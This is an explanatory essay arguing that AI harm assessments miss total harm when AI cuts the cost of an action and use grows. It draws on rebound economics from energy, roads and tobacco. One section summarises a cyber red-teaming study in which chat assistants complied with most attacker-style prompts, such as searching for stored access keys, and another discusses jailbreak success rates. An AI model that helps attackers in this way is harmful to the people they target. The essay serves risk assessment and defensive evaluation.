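# Why harm assessments of AI fail when lower costs change how systems are used

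## What AI harm assessments measure and what they hold fixed

An AI harm assessment estimates the damage that an AI system does or might do to its users or other people. Developers assess models before releasing them, and companies and public agencies assess systems before putting them to work. Most assessments measure the harm from a single act, such as one prompt, decision or task, and leave out how many acts there will be. This omission matters because AI lowers the cost of many acts, and people often do more of something when it costs less.

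In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency reviews 10,000 claims a year, and its staff wrongly refuse 5 of every 100. The agency tests an AI reviewer on old files and finds 3 wrongful refusals per 100. In its assessment, the agency reports a 40 per cent fall in wrongful refusals, which is correct as a rate per review. But a review that used to take an officer two hours now takes seconds, so the agency begins to review all 50,000 of its claimants every year. Wrongful refusals rise from 500 to 1,500 a year. The agency had not calculated that the new system would do less harm in total only if it stayed below about 16,700 reviews a year.

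Here, a use is one act done with the system, such as one review. Harm per use is the expected harm from one use, which is 0.05 wrongful refusals before the change and 0.03 after it. Total harm over a stated period is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. A fixed-use assessment is an estimate that assumes the number and kind of uses will stay the same when the system is introduced.

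The cost of an action is everything that burdens or deters whoever takes it, including money, time, skill, physical danger, the need for someone's approval and the blame if things go wrong. For the agency, the main cost was officers' time. For a would-be hacker it may be skill, and for a government considering an air strike it may be the danger to its pilots. An AI system can greatly lower this cost without changing the price in money, for instance by removing the need for an expert to approve the action. Elasticity measures how strongly use responds to cost, as the percentage rise in uses when the cost falls by one per cent.

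### Prompts, tasks and queries

Many safety tests of language models use a fixed list of prompts and measure how often the model complies with harmful requests or how often its help is correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, ran such a test to show its limits. They wrote 100 neutrally worded prompts of the sort an attacker might put to a chat assistant in the middle of a job, such as how to search a Linux system for stored access keys. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the prompts and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. These rates are for single requests, but an attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again, and whether they do depends on how much time and money another try takes.

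Some harm appears only over many prompts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and within the rules, but over many sessions the user finds it harder to consider any other explanation. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration and have no evidence that it happens in every system. If they are right about the mechanism, harm per use changes with the number of uses, and a test of single outputs gets both wrong.

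The benefits agency used another common method, comparison with a human baseline. Assessors have people and the AI system decide the same batch of cases, then compare error rates. This method keeps the number of cases equal by design, and it tends to leave out price, the factor most likely to change that number. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, did measure price in 2024. In the results that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite, AI cost about one thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could complete, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown. One debugging job took less than $2 of computing, against more than two hours of a skilled person's time.

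Uplift trials address misuse more directly. Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases what a person can do or the risk they pose. Researchers compare the results of a group that does a task with the system and a group that does the same task without it. Some cyber benchmarks do this with capture-the-flag exercises, contests in which players break into practice systems. The design is good at isolating the tool's effect on someone who is already trying. It cannot detect a change in how many people try, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task.

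Environmental figures have the same gap. Energy per query is total energy divided by the number of queries, so it doesn't measure how much a system is used. If a company halves its energy per query but its users send three times as many queries, its electricity use rises by 50 per cent.

### The missing frequency term

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the network company Cisco, built their test to support a more general complaint that capability benchmarks cover only part of a risk assessment. Engineers normally assess risk by identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to benchmark identifies a hazard. The model's score then helps estimate the frequency, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. The rest of the frequency estimate depends on what attackers choose to do, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

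They name four things that drive the choice: whether the tool cuts the cost of existing operations, whether it lets an attacker target many victims at once, whether people with little expertise can use it, and whether it helps attacks get past defences. All four affect the cost of an action in the broad sense, which includes the attacker's risk of detection.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and language models write fluent email for almost nothing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains.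 Its counts then stayed roughly stable. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never what limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention an older argument by Cormac Herley that scammers make their emails clumsy on purpose, so that only the most gullible recipients reply. If he is right, testing a model's fluency is the wrong way to measure how much it helps scammers.

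Adding frequency lowered Lukošiūtė and Swanda's estimate of the risk. They rated it as moderate because chat assistance made attackers modestly faster but did not bring dramatic scaling or large savings, and did not enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks. The test scores alone look alarming, since the assistant complied nine times in ten and was right about half the time.

That rating is uncertain because it rests on a verbal judgement about attackers, with no estimate of the number of attempts, and the phishing counts run only to 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may have been slow. They would be more worried by a freely downloadable model without safety training that scored much higher on their test, or by cheap automation of the steps that follow a break-in during a ransomware attack. The doubts about the rating don't affect the point about method, which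 is that two people could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about the risk because they disagree about how often people will use the model.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. Many of these frameworks use capability thresholds. When tests show that a model has a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the company must tighten its security or restrict the model's release. Lawmakers have used computing power as a rough stand-in for ability. The EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that all such rules specify what developers must do as capability rises,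 but little about who is allowed to obtain the capability later. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose framework lists restricting access to vetted users among its safeguards. But a threshold on its own depends only on the model, not on how many people have access to it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent. One criterion covers whether a company watches for changes outside the model that alter the risk, such as more capable attackers or a falling cost of getting dangerous help out of a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, for taking account of information from outside model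 testing. Meta scored 25 per cent for acknowledging that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse".

None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risk models, the step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, or stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. None committed to a firm, measurable standard for its safeguards either. Stelling and colleagues suggest something like a success rate below 1 per cent for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's protections. Such a standard would be an improvement, but it would still be a rate per attempt, so at 1 per cent, an increase from a thousand attempts to a million would raise the number of successes from ten to ten thousand.

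A company can include cost in a threshold. One of Meta's scenarios describes a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company "for significantly less than cost of services on black market". Clauses on marginal risk, by contrast, consider only the risk that one developer adds. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Each developer's increment may well be small even as the number of people with access keeps growing.

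The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's document, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

European law goes further by requiring some organisations to record the amount of use. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. According to *Article 27*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

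In the assessment, the organisation describes six things: the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of intended use, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the result to the national market surveillance authority. If the organisation considers that any of the six has changed, it must update the information.

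Nobody has to comply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the starting date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date. The amendment changed Article 27 only where it deals with overlapping data protection assessments and the official questionnaire, so the frequency requirement stands. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft of the questionnaire.

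A declared frequency is a statement of intent, though, and the law does not require a forecast. The benefits agency could truthfully enter 10,000 reviews a year, its caseload when it filled in the form. It would have to update the entry only after reviews had jumped to 50,000, and only if it judged the entry out of date. Article 27 does not require anyone to multiply the frequency by the risk of harm. Each organisation also reports only for itself, so if three hundred towns adopt the same system, each declares its own modest frequency and the article does not produce a total.

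The transitional rules also fail to account for increased use. For systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending law, a supplier may keep selling units of the same model under this exemption as long as the design stays the same. A private lender could therefore use an old system ten times as often, or ten more lenders could buy it, without bringing it under the Act.

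### Why assessors hold use fixed

Assessors have good reasons to use a fixed list of prompts. Two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. Li and colleagues, who want assessors to follow users over long periods, concede that output tests often have a clear target and a repeatable scoring procedure, while studies of long-term use require choices about outcome, duration and baseline that others could dispute. Fixing the tasks also makes comparisons between models fair. If one model had a million users and another a thousand, their raw counts of harmful outputs would mostly reflect their popularity and be of little use to a developer choosing which to release.

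A simple fixed test can sometimes show that a model poses little risk, however widely it is used. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with simple, inexpensive tests and moving to harder ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Its example is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the exact section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even with that help is unlikely to find flaws in real software, and if harm per use is close to zero, the number of uses hardly matters. A pass is much weaker evidence of what a model could do in a real attack, because real attackers get no such hints. The paper treats the scale of deployment, including the number of potential users, as an early indicator that helps a regulator decide how demanding an evaluation to require.

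Holding use fixed also means that assessors don't have to guess how people will behave, and such guesses can be badly wrong. An assessor who included a forecast of use in a phishing assessment in late 2022 would probably have predicted a wave of attacks that did not appear in the counts for the next two years.

A related argument is that nobody can predict which capabilities criminals will take up, so it is better to test broadly and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that their own list of factors has probably missed some crucial ones. But they argue that researchers have limited time to build defences, so to decide which threats to work on first, they need at least a rough estimate of how often attackers will use each capability.

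## How total harm changes when an action becomes cheaper

A rough estimate of future use is often enough to tell whether total harm will rise, because it only has to show whether use will grow by a larger factor than harm per use falls. Let N be the yearly number of uses before an AI system arrives and h the harm per use, and let N' and h' be the same quantities afterwards. Total harm goes from N × h to N' × h', so it rises whenever N'/N is greater than h/h'. For the benefits agency, h/h' is 5/3, which gives its limit of about 16,700 reviews.

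To predict N', an assessor needs the elasticity of use, e. If e stays the same however far the cost has already fallen, use grows to

N' = N × (c/c')^e

Substituting this into the condition N'/N > h/h' and taking logarithms gives the break-even elasticity, at which growth in use exactly cancels the fall in harm per use:

break-even e = ln(h/h') / ln(c/c')

If an AI system cuts the cost of an action tenfold and halves the harm per use, total harm stays the same when the elasticity of use with respect to cost is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. At an elasticity of 0.5, use grows to 3.2 times its original level and total harm rises by 58 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.2, use grows to 1.6 times its original level and total harm falls by 21 per cent.

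An elasticity of 0.30 is low. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) gives 0.3 to 0.4 as typical long-run values for the response of energy demand to price, which economists regard as weak. If use of the AI system responded just as weakly to its lower cost, the increase in use would be enough to cancel the benefit of halving the harm per use.

### Why the threshold for fuel is one

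The better-known rule in energy economics is that efficiency increases total consumption only if the elasticity is above one. This is the same formula with the two ratios set equal. Doubling a car's fuel efficiency halves the fuel used per kilometre and, if the fuel price is unchanged, the fuel cost per kilometre. So h/h' (with fuel in place of harm) and c/c' are both 2, and the break-even elasticity is exactly 1. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give an example with an elasticity of 0.1, where a 10 per cent improvement in efficiency cuts fuel use by about 9 per cent and extra driving offsets the rest of the expected saving.

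People in the AI industry often call this rule Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) defines the paradox for AI as a price elasticity greater than one in size, which means that use rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. This threshold matters to a company selling AI because, above it, cutting prices increases revenue. The threshold has no particular bearing on harm, since an AI system can make an act a hundred times cheaper while reducing the harm of each act by a fifth, or not at all.

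The break-even elasticity varies widely with the two ratios:

| Fall in cost | Harm per use falls by 20% | Harm per use halves | Harm per use falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Tenfold | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Hundredfold | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If harm per use stays the same, the break-even elasticity is zero, so any growth in use raises total harm. If each use becomes more harmful, total harm can rise even when use falls slightly.

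Making an action safer for the user can increase its use, as a lower price can, because danger to oneself is a deterrent. *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter on tobacco policy from the US National Academies, describes how a less dangerous product can draw in new users, give current ones less reason to quit and tempt former ones back. Current users may also use more. But a wrongful refusal hurts the claimant, and the official who orders the review may never notice whether such errors have become rarer.

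### Rebound and backfire as percentages

Rebound expresses the same result as a share of the saving that people expected. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, define it for energy as one minus the actual saving divided by the expected saving. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate it with an air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner's response adds 1 kilowatt-hour, rebound is 10 per cent. They note that one can define rebound for emissions as well, which do not always move in step with energy. For harm, the expected saving is N × (h − h'), and the definition reduces to

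rebound = (N'/N − 1) / (h/h' − 1)

Rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire, and it leaves total harm higher than before. The benefits agency expected 200 fewer wrongful refusals a year and got 1,000 more, a rebound of 600 per cent. Rebound can also be negative, if use falls and harm drops by more than expected.

The rebound percentage is a poor guide when harm per use hardly changes. Suppose wrongful refusals had fallen only from 5 to 4.9 per hundred reviews while the number of reviews doubled. Rebound would be 4,900 per cent, mostly because the expected reduction in harm was so small. If the rate had not fallen at all, the formula would divide by zero. AI may well lower costs without making each use safer, so the change in total harm is usually the better figure to report.

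The common shortcut of reading the elasticity directly as the rebound works only for small changes. Gillingham and colleagues say that for such changes, an elasticity of 0.5 means people take back half of the energy saving. If efficiency doubles, the same elasticity raises driving by 41 per cent, and the rebound is 41 per cent rather than 50.

Gillingham and colleagues also object to treating rebound as bad in itself. People drive more or cool their homes more because they value it, so the extra use leaves society worse off only if it harms others more than it benefits users. The same is true of some uses of AI. The agency's additional reviews might recover money paid in error, which an assessor would have to weigh against the wrongful refusals. The argument is weak for fraud, because few people would count the fraudster's gain as a benefit.

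### When new uses replace other acts

So far the calculation has treated every additional use as an addition to the world's harm. Some of them replace something else, which may have been worse. Let s be the share of new uses that replace another act, and a the harm of that act. Then

change in total harm = N × (h' − h) + (N' − N) × (h' − s × a)

The first term is the gain on the old uses. The second is the harm of the new uses minus the harm they prevent, which is negative when s × a is greater than h'.

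Suppose the benefits agency had already been using a crude computer check on 30,000 of its other 40,000 claimants, and that the check wrongly stopped payments in 6 per cent of cases. The AI review now replaces that check and also covers the remaining 10,000 claimants, so three quarters of the new reviews are replacements, and a is 0.06. The agency's existing reviews produce 200 fewer wrongful refusals, as before. The new reviews produce 1,200 but prevent 1,800, so total harm falls by 800 cases a year even though the number of reviews has grown fivefold. Total harm would have fallen as long as at least 42 per cent of the new reviews replaced the crude check.

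The result is very sensitive to s. Harm would have fallen by 1,400 cases if every new review had replaced a crude check, and risen by 1,000 if none had. Environmental assessments of recycling depend on a similar rate, because recycling aluminium helps the environment mainly by preventing the production of new metal. Many assessments assume the most favourable value, that each recycled tonne prevents a tonne of new metal, without giving a reason. Zink, Geyer and Startz criticise this assumption in *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling* (2018), because the market determines the rate, which can be zero, or even negative if recycling stimulates the production of new metal.

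Tobacco research offers cases in which more use could mean less harm. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* (2005) measures the health burden of a product as the share of adults using it times its risk relative to cigarettes. If 20 per cent of adults smoke, the burden is 0.2. If every adult instead inhaled nicotine with a tenth of the risk, there would be five times as many users but half the burden, 0.1. This assumes that cigarettes disappear. If half the smokers also kept smoking and the risks simply added up, the burden would return to 0.2.

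*Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* (Lund and Vedoy, 2019) cites a modelling study of snus, a moist smokeless tobacco. The study estimated that 14 to 25 people who had never smoked would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one new tobacco user choosing it over cigarettes. New snus users therefore lower total harm if more than about one in 15 of them, or one in 26 on the more favourable figure, would otherwise have smoked. Daily snus use among Norwegian women aged 16 to 24 rose from 1.1 per cent in 2003 to 15.9 per cent in 2017. The effect on health depends on how many of these snus users would otherwise have smoked, which nobody can observe directly.

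### Existing users and new ones

Use can grow because the same people do more or because more people take part. The National Academies use a formula from MacCoun and Reuter in which total harm is harmfulness per use, times uses per user, times the number of users. If uses per user and the number of users each have their own elasticity with respect to cost, the elasticity of total use is the sum of the two. For example, if the elasticity is 0.2 for the number of users and 0.1 for uses per user, the total is 0.3, and a tenfold fall in cost doubles use.

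Dimitropoulos and Sorrell also consider the size of each use. More efficient refrigerators will probably not run for more hours, but people may buy more of them and choose larger ones. Counting refrigerators would not show the change in size, just as counting an AI system's tasks would not show whether each task had grown longer or affected more people.

New users often take longer to appear. Narayanan and Pace give the example of electricity, which was first used for lighting. Its later uses far exceeded lighting, but many took years to emerge. If researchers measure elasticity among a product's first customers soon after a price cut, they will miss most of this later use.

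New users may also do more or less harm per use than existing ones. A high cost tends to keep out people without training, so those who enter when it falls may make more mistakes. A high cost also discourages acts with a weak justification. An agency that can afford only 10,000 reviews will pick the claims that look most doubtful. When it reviews everyone, a larger share of those at risk of a wrongful refusal are people it had no reason to suspect. In deliberate misuse, new users may do less harm per use, because the most capable and determined attackers were already active at the old cost.

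Suppose existing users carry out 1,000 acts a year, and a new system cuts the harm from each act from 0.10 units to 0.05. New users add 2,000 acts. If each of these causes 0.02 units of harm, total harm falls from 100 to 90 even though use triples. If each causes 0.08, total harm rises to 210. An assessor who tested only existing users would apply 0.05 to all 3,000 acts and predict 150, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

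Users who each do little harm can together cause much of the total. In research that the National Academies cite, light drinkers accounted for almost half of the damage associated with alcohol because there were so many of them, even though each had only a small to moderate chance of an accident or injury.

### What stops use from growing

People eventually have enough of most things. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound from better heating to fall quickly once rooms are warmer than 22°C, and to be larger among poor households, whose homes start further from a comfortable temperature.

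Saturation has a narrower meaning in Narayanan and Pace's model, where AI and human labour compete for the same spending. If the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between the two as relative prices change) is 3, the price elasticity of AI is 2 when AI has half of the spending, 1.2 when it has nine tenths and 1 when it has everything. The paradox ends at that point because no human work is left to replace. But use still doubles every time the price halves, and an elasticity of 1 is far above the break-even elasticity of 0.30 in the example of the tenfold fall in cost.

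A limited number of targets caps total harm more firmly. If the benefits agency had only 16,000 claimants and reviewed each of them once a year, its wrongful refusals could not exceed the old total, whatever the elasticity. But this cap holds only while the agency reviews each claimant once a year, and it could easily switch to monthly reviews when each one takes seconds.

The most important limit on how much more often people take an action is often that AI makes only part of it cheaper. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell quote figures for US car travel in which drivers' time costs more than six times as much as fuel. Even free fuel would therefore cut the combined cost by less than a seventh, and most people would not spend many more hours driving because of it.

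Suppose that drafting accounts for 60 per cent of the cost of an official decision and a manager's approval for the other 40 per cent. If AI makes drafting a hundred times cheaper, the decision becomes only about 2.5 times cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows by 57 per cent. An assessor who applied the same elasticity to the hundredfold fall in drafting costs would have predicted ten times as many decisions. Narayanan and Pace make a similar point about work that people and AI do together, where the falling price of AI may overstate the fall in the cost of the task. If the agency later drops the manager's approval, the forecast changes again, because the cost of approval was limiting use.

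### The Lucas critique

All of these forecasts use an elasticity measured under earlier conditions. The economist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gave the classic argument against relying on such numbers. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data on spending, investment and prices, then used them to predict which government policies would work best. Lucas objected that the coefficients reflected people's decisions, which depended on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the coefficients, so a comparison that holds the coefficients fixed is invalid.

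One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. When the price of a producer's goods rises, the producer cannot immediately tell whether demand for them has risen or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Higher inflation therefore goes with higher output in the data. But if the government permanently raises inflation to exploit this, producers come to expect it and output returns to its normal path.

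Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. He argued that this accuracy was no evidence of how they would perform under a new policy, and warned of "large, unpredictable errors" over the longer term.

He was writing about government policy, so applying his point to the cost of an action is an analogy. It seems a fair one, because an elasticity of use also summarises what particular people did under particular conditions. For example, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell report that energy demand tends to respond more strongly when prices rise than when they fall, apparently because people insulate their homes when energy is expensive and the insulation stays in place afterwards. An elasticity from a period of rising prices would therefore overstate the response to a price cut.

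The elasticity of demand also changes as a product gets cheaper. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) found, in two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, that demand was at first highly elastic and later satiated. If, hypothetically, the elasticity is 1.5 over the first tenfold fall in cost and 0.1 over the next, use grows about 40-fold. Someone who measured only the first fall and assumed a constant elasticity would have predicted 1,000-fold growth. Predictions can also be too low if new kinds of use become worthwhile only below a certain cost, because earlier data would not include them.

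Small errors in the elasticity matter much more when the fall in cost is large. For a 10 per cent fall, elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 imply growth in use of 3 and 8 per cent, and the difference would rarely affect a decision. For a thousandfold fall, they imply that use grows to 8 and 126 times its original level. Heun and colleagues complain that energy studies tend to apply constant elasticities to large improvements, when the approximation is good only for small ones.

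The break-even elasticity is less fragile because it depends only on the changes in cost and in harm per use. An assessor can treat e as the average elasticity over the whole fall in cost, even if elasticity varies along the way, and ask whether that average is likely to exceed the break-even value. If cost falls a thousandfold and harm per use halves, the break-even elasticity is 0.10. An assessor who believes only that the average lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can be confident that total harm will rise, but can't say whether it will be closer to 4 times its old level or 63 times.

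## Rebound estimates from energy, roads, medicine and safety equipment

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that burning coal more efficiently would increase Britain's total consumption, contrary to the common view that it would help the country cope with scarce coal. His reasoning has the same form as the formula for total harm, since the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount burned in each. If a blast furnace needs less coal, ironmaking becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, and iron gets cheaper and sells more widely. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its old level while total consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

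Jevons didn't separate the effect of efficiency from other causes of the rising demand for iron, and a writer he quotes credits the better furnaces with only part of the growth. He also left household coal out of his argument. If families put up with colder rooms, he expected most of the coal they saved to stay in the ground, because they would be giving up warmth rather than getting it more cheaply.

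Jevons's history of the steam engine shows why early data can mislead. Thomas Savery's engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines did 10 to 15 times as much work per bushel of coal as the early ones, and mines, factories and ships adopted them.

Growth of this kind can also end, but an assessor may have to wait decades for that. Fix (2024) points out in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* that British coal output peaked in 1913 and is now below its level in 1700. The peak came 48 years after Jevons's book.

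### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Economists distinguish kinds of rebound by how far the effects spread. Direct rebound is extra use of whatever became cheaper, such as longer trips in a car that needs less fuel. Indirect rebound is the energy used when people spend the savings on something else, such as a flight. If millions of people buy efficient cars, lower demand for petrol also reduces its price, which encourages other people to burn more of it. Economy-wide rebound is the total of all these effects, including those of any extra economic growth.

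Estimates of direct rebound vary a lot. The International Risk Governance Council (2013), a non-profit foundation, in a review that is also called *The Rebound Effect*, found a range of 0 to 60 per cent for homes and 4 to 87 per cent for transport. CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, lists the results of individual studies, including these:

| Change | Rebound | What the study measured |
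|---|---|---|
| Personal car use | About 10% in one study, 26% in another | Distance travelled |
| Car sharing in Paris | 68–77% | Carbon dioxide emissions |
| Road freight | 24% | Energy use |
| Road freight | 50–60% | Tonnes of freight moved |
| Household heating | 5–23% across three studies | Emissions, including indirect rebound |
| Subsidised new appliances | 72–100% | Energy use |

The highest figures have particular explanations. Car sharing in Paris would take cars off the road and make driving quicker, and the city has many public transport passengers who could then switch to cars. A rural area where nearly everyone already drives would have fewer people to switch. The Paris study found that also reducing road capacity would halve the rebound. In the appliance study, poorer households received subsidies to replace old appliances. New models often have features that use a lot of power,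 such as ice dispensers, and a household that replaces a broken appliance starts using electricity it wasn't using before.

CREDS cites studies in which the rebound from working from home exceeded 100 per cent, meaning that people travelled more overall. Remote workers often live further from the office, so they make fewer but longer commutes, and they may travel more in their free time.

Rebound estimates also depend on which harm researchers count. In one Australian study of dietary change in the CREDS list, rebound was 45 to 55 per cent for emissions but 112 to 124 per cent for energy, because people spent less on food and used the savings to buy other things. The change in diet therefore reduced total emissions but increased total energy use.

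### Estimates for whole economies

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Twenty-one of the studies used computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for how producers, consumers and markets respond to one another. Researchers typically run such a model with and without a 5 or 10 per cent improvement in efficiency and compare the energy use. Across these 21 studies, the average rebound was 58 per cent and the median was 55 per cent. The 12 studies that used other methods averaged 71 per cent.

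The results behind these averages are very sensitive to assumptions. A model of Spain gave a rebound of 87 per cent, but the result ranged from 15 to 230 per cent under different assumptions. A model of Scotland gave more than 130 per cent, while a similar one for the whole United Kingdom gave about 30, mainly because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales and could sell more if production became cheaper. Rebound in these models is also larger if firms can easily substitute energy for labour or machinery, and Brockway and colleagues find only a weak link between the ease of substitution that modellers assume and measured values.

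Narrower efficiency improvements can produce smaller rebounds. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) describes a model of Scottish commercial transport in which a 5 per cent improvement in the efficiency of oil use produced a rebound of 36.5 per cent in the short run and 38.3 per cent in the long run.

The highest estimates that many researchers take seriously come from statistics on actual energy use. In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2019), Bruns, Moneta and Stern analysed US energy use, national income and energy prices together. They treated sudden drops in energy use that changes in income and prices did not explain as improvements in efficiency, then followed energy use over the next six years. In monthly data from 1992 to 2016, about 76 to 90 per cent of the saving had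 disappeared after one year, depending on the statistical method, and practically all of it after four. In quarterly data going back to 1973, the loss was 108 to 117 per cent of the saving after four years, though with wide margins of error (81 to 138 per cent for one of the estimates). In the published article (2021), they concluded that efficiency saves no energy in the long run.

Santetti applied a related method, which lets the response change over time, to the high and low points of US business cycles between 1980 and 2020. At the high points, his main estimates of rebound are 69 to 87 per cent after one year and 94 to 100 per cent after three. Rebound was largest in the 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the economy was growing quickly.

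Santetti's result is weaker evidence than it looks. He removes the long-run trend from energy use and studies the fluctuations around it. Such fluctuations tend to die out whatever caused them, and his formula counts this as rebound. If an invention lowered energy use permanently, much of the saving would be in the trend he removes. Bruns and colleagues have a related problem because they never observe efficiency itself. If some of the drops in energy use they found had temporary causes, such as a publicity campaign to save energy, their method would count the recovery as rebound too.

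They acknowledge that their method can also err in the other direction, because it misses any rebound that arrives with the new technology. American carmakers used much of the improvement in engines to make cars more powerful. Over a few decades, horsepower rose by 80 per cent and weight by 12 per cent, but fuel economy rose by only 6.5 per cent, so someone who looked only at fuel economy would conclude that engines had barely improved.

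### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a figure for extra driving and a figure for a whole economy measure different things. A direct rebound of 10 per cent for cars is compatible with an economy-wide rebound of 50. But researchers also disagree when they study the same economies over the same period. An earlier study by Brockway and others estimated economy-wide rebound from 1980 to 2010 in two ways:

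| Country | Estimate from the efficiency of energy conversion | Estimate from economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 54% |
| China | 208% | 77% |

The first method relates energy use to how efficiently an economy turns fuel into useful work. The second estimates how much economic growth came from better technology and how much energy that growth required. Brockway and colleagues think the second method's figures are almost certainly too low, because it counts only rebound caused by growth. Even so, it gives the higher figure for two of the three countries. Rebound is highest in China under both methods, but little else can safely be concluded from the table.

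Rebound also depends on how much the efficiency improvement costs. Most of the economic models treat improvements as free, and only one of the 21 includes the required investment in its main estimate. A household that has to pay for insulation has less money to spend on other things. Bruns and colleagues note that policies forcing people to buy costly efficient equipment probably reduce energy use by more than the engineering estimate, which would be a negative rebound. Their own estimate of about 100 per cent applies to inventions that lower costs.

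In the 2016 version of their article on efficiency policy, discussed earlier, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner argue that people have overstated rebound as a reason to give up on efficiency. They found little support for backfire and thought the wider economic effects were too poorly understood to justify confident claims. The International Risk Governance Council likewise found very little evidence of backfire from household investments in rich countries, though it expected larger rebound in poorer countries and in industry. Unlike household heating, products such as I-beams and electricity can be sold to new buyers abroad.

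The evidence suggests that rebound is substantial but usually cancels only part of the saving. Historical comparisons give some reason to suspect that it is at the higher end of the estimates. Developing countries can now buy much more efficient products than rich countries could when they had the same income, yet their growth has required about as much energy. These comparisons can't show that efficiency caused the extra use, because people and industries may have shifted towards energy-intensive goods for other reasons.

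### Roads that fill up

A new road saves drivers time when existing roads are congested, which encourages them to drive more. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that the distance people drive in American metropolitan areas grows almost exactly in proportion to the length of urban interstate highway lanes, so 10 per cent more lane length leads to about 10 per cent more driving.

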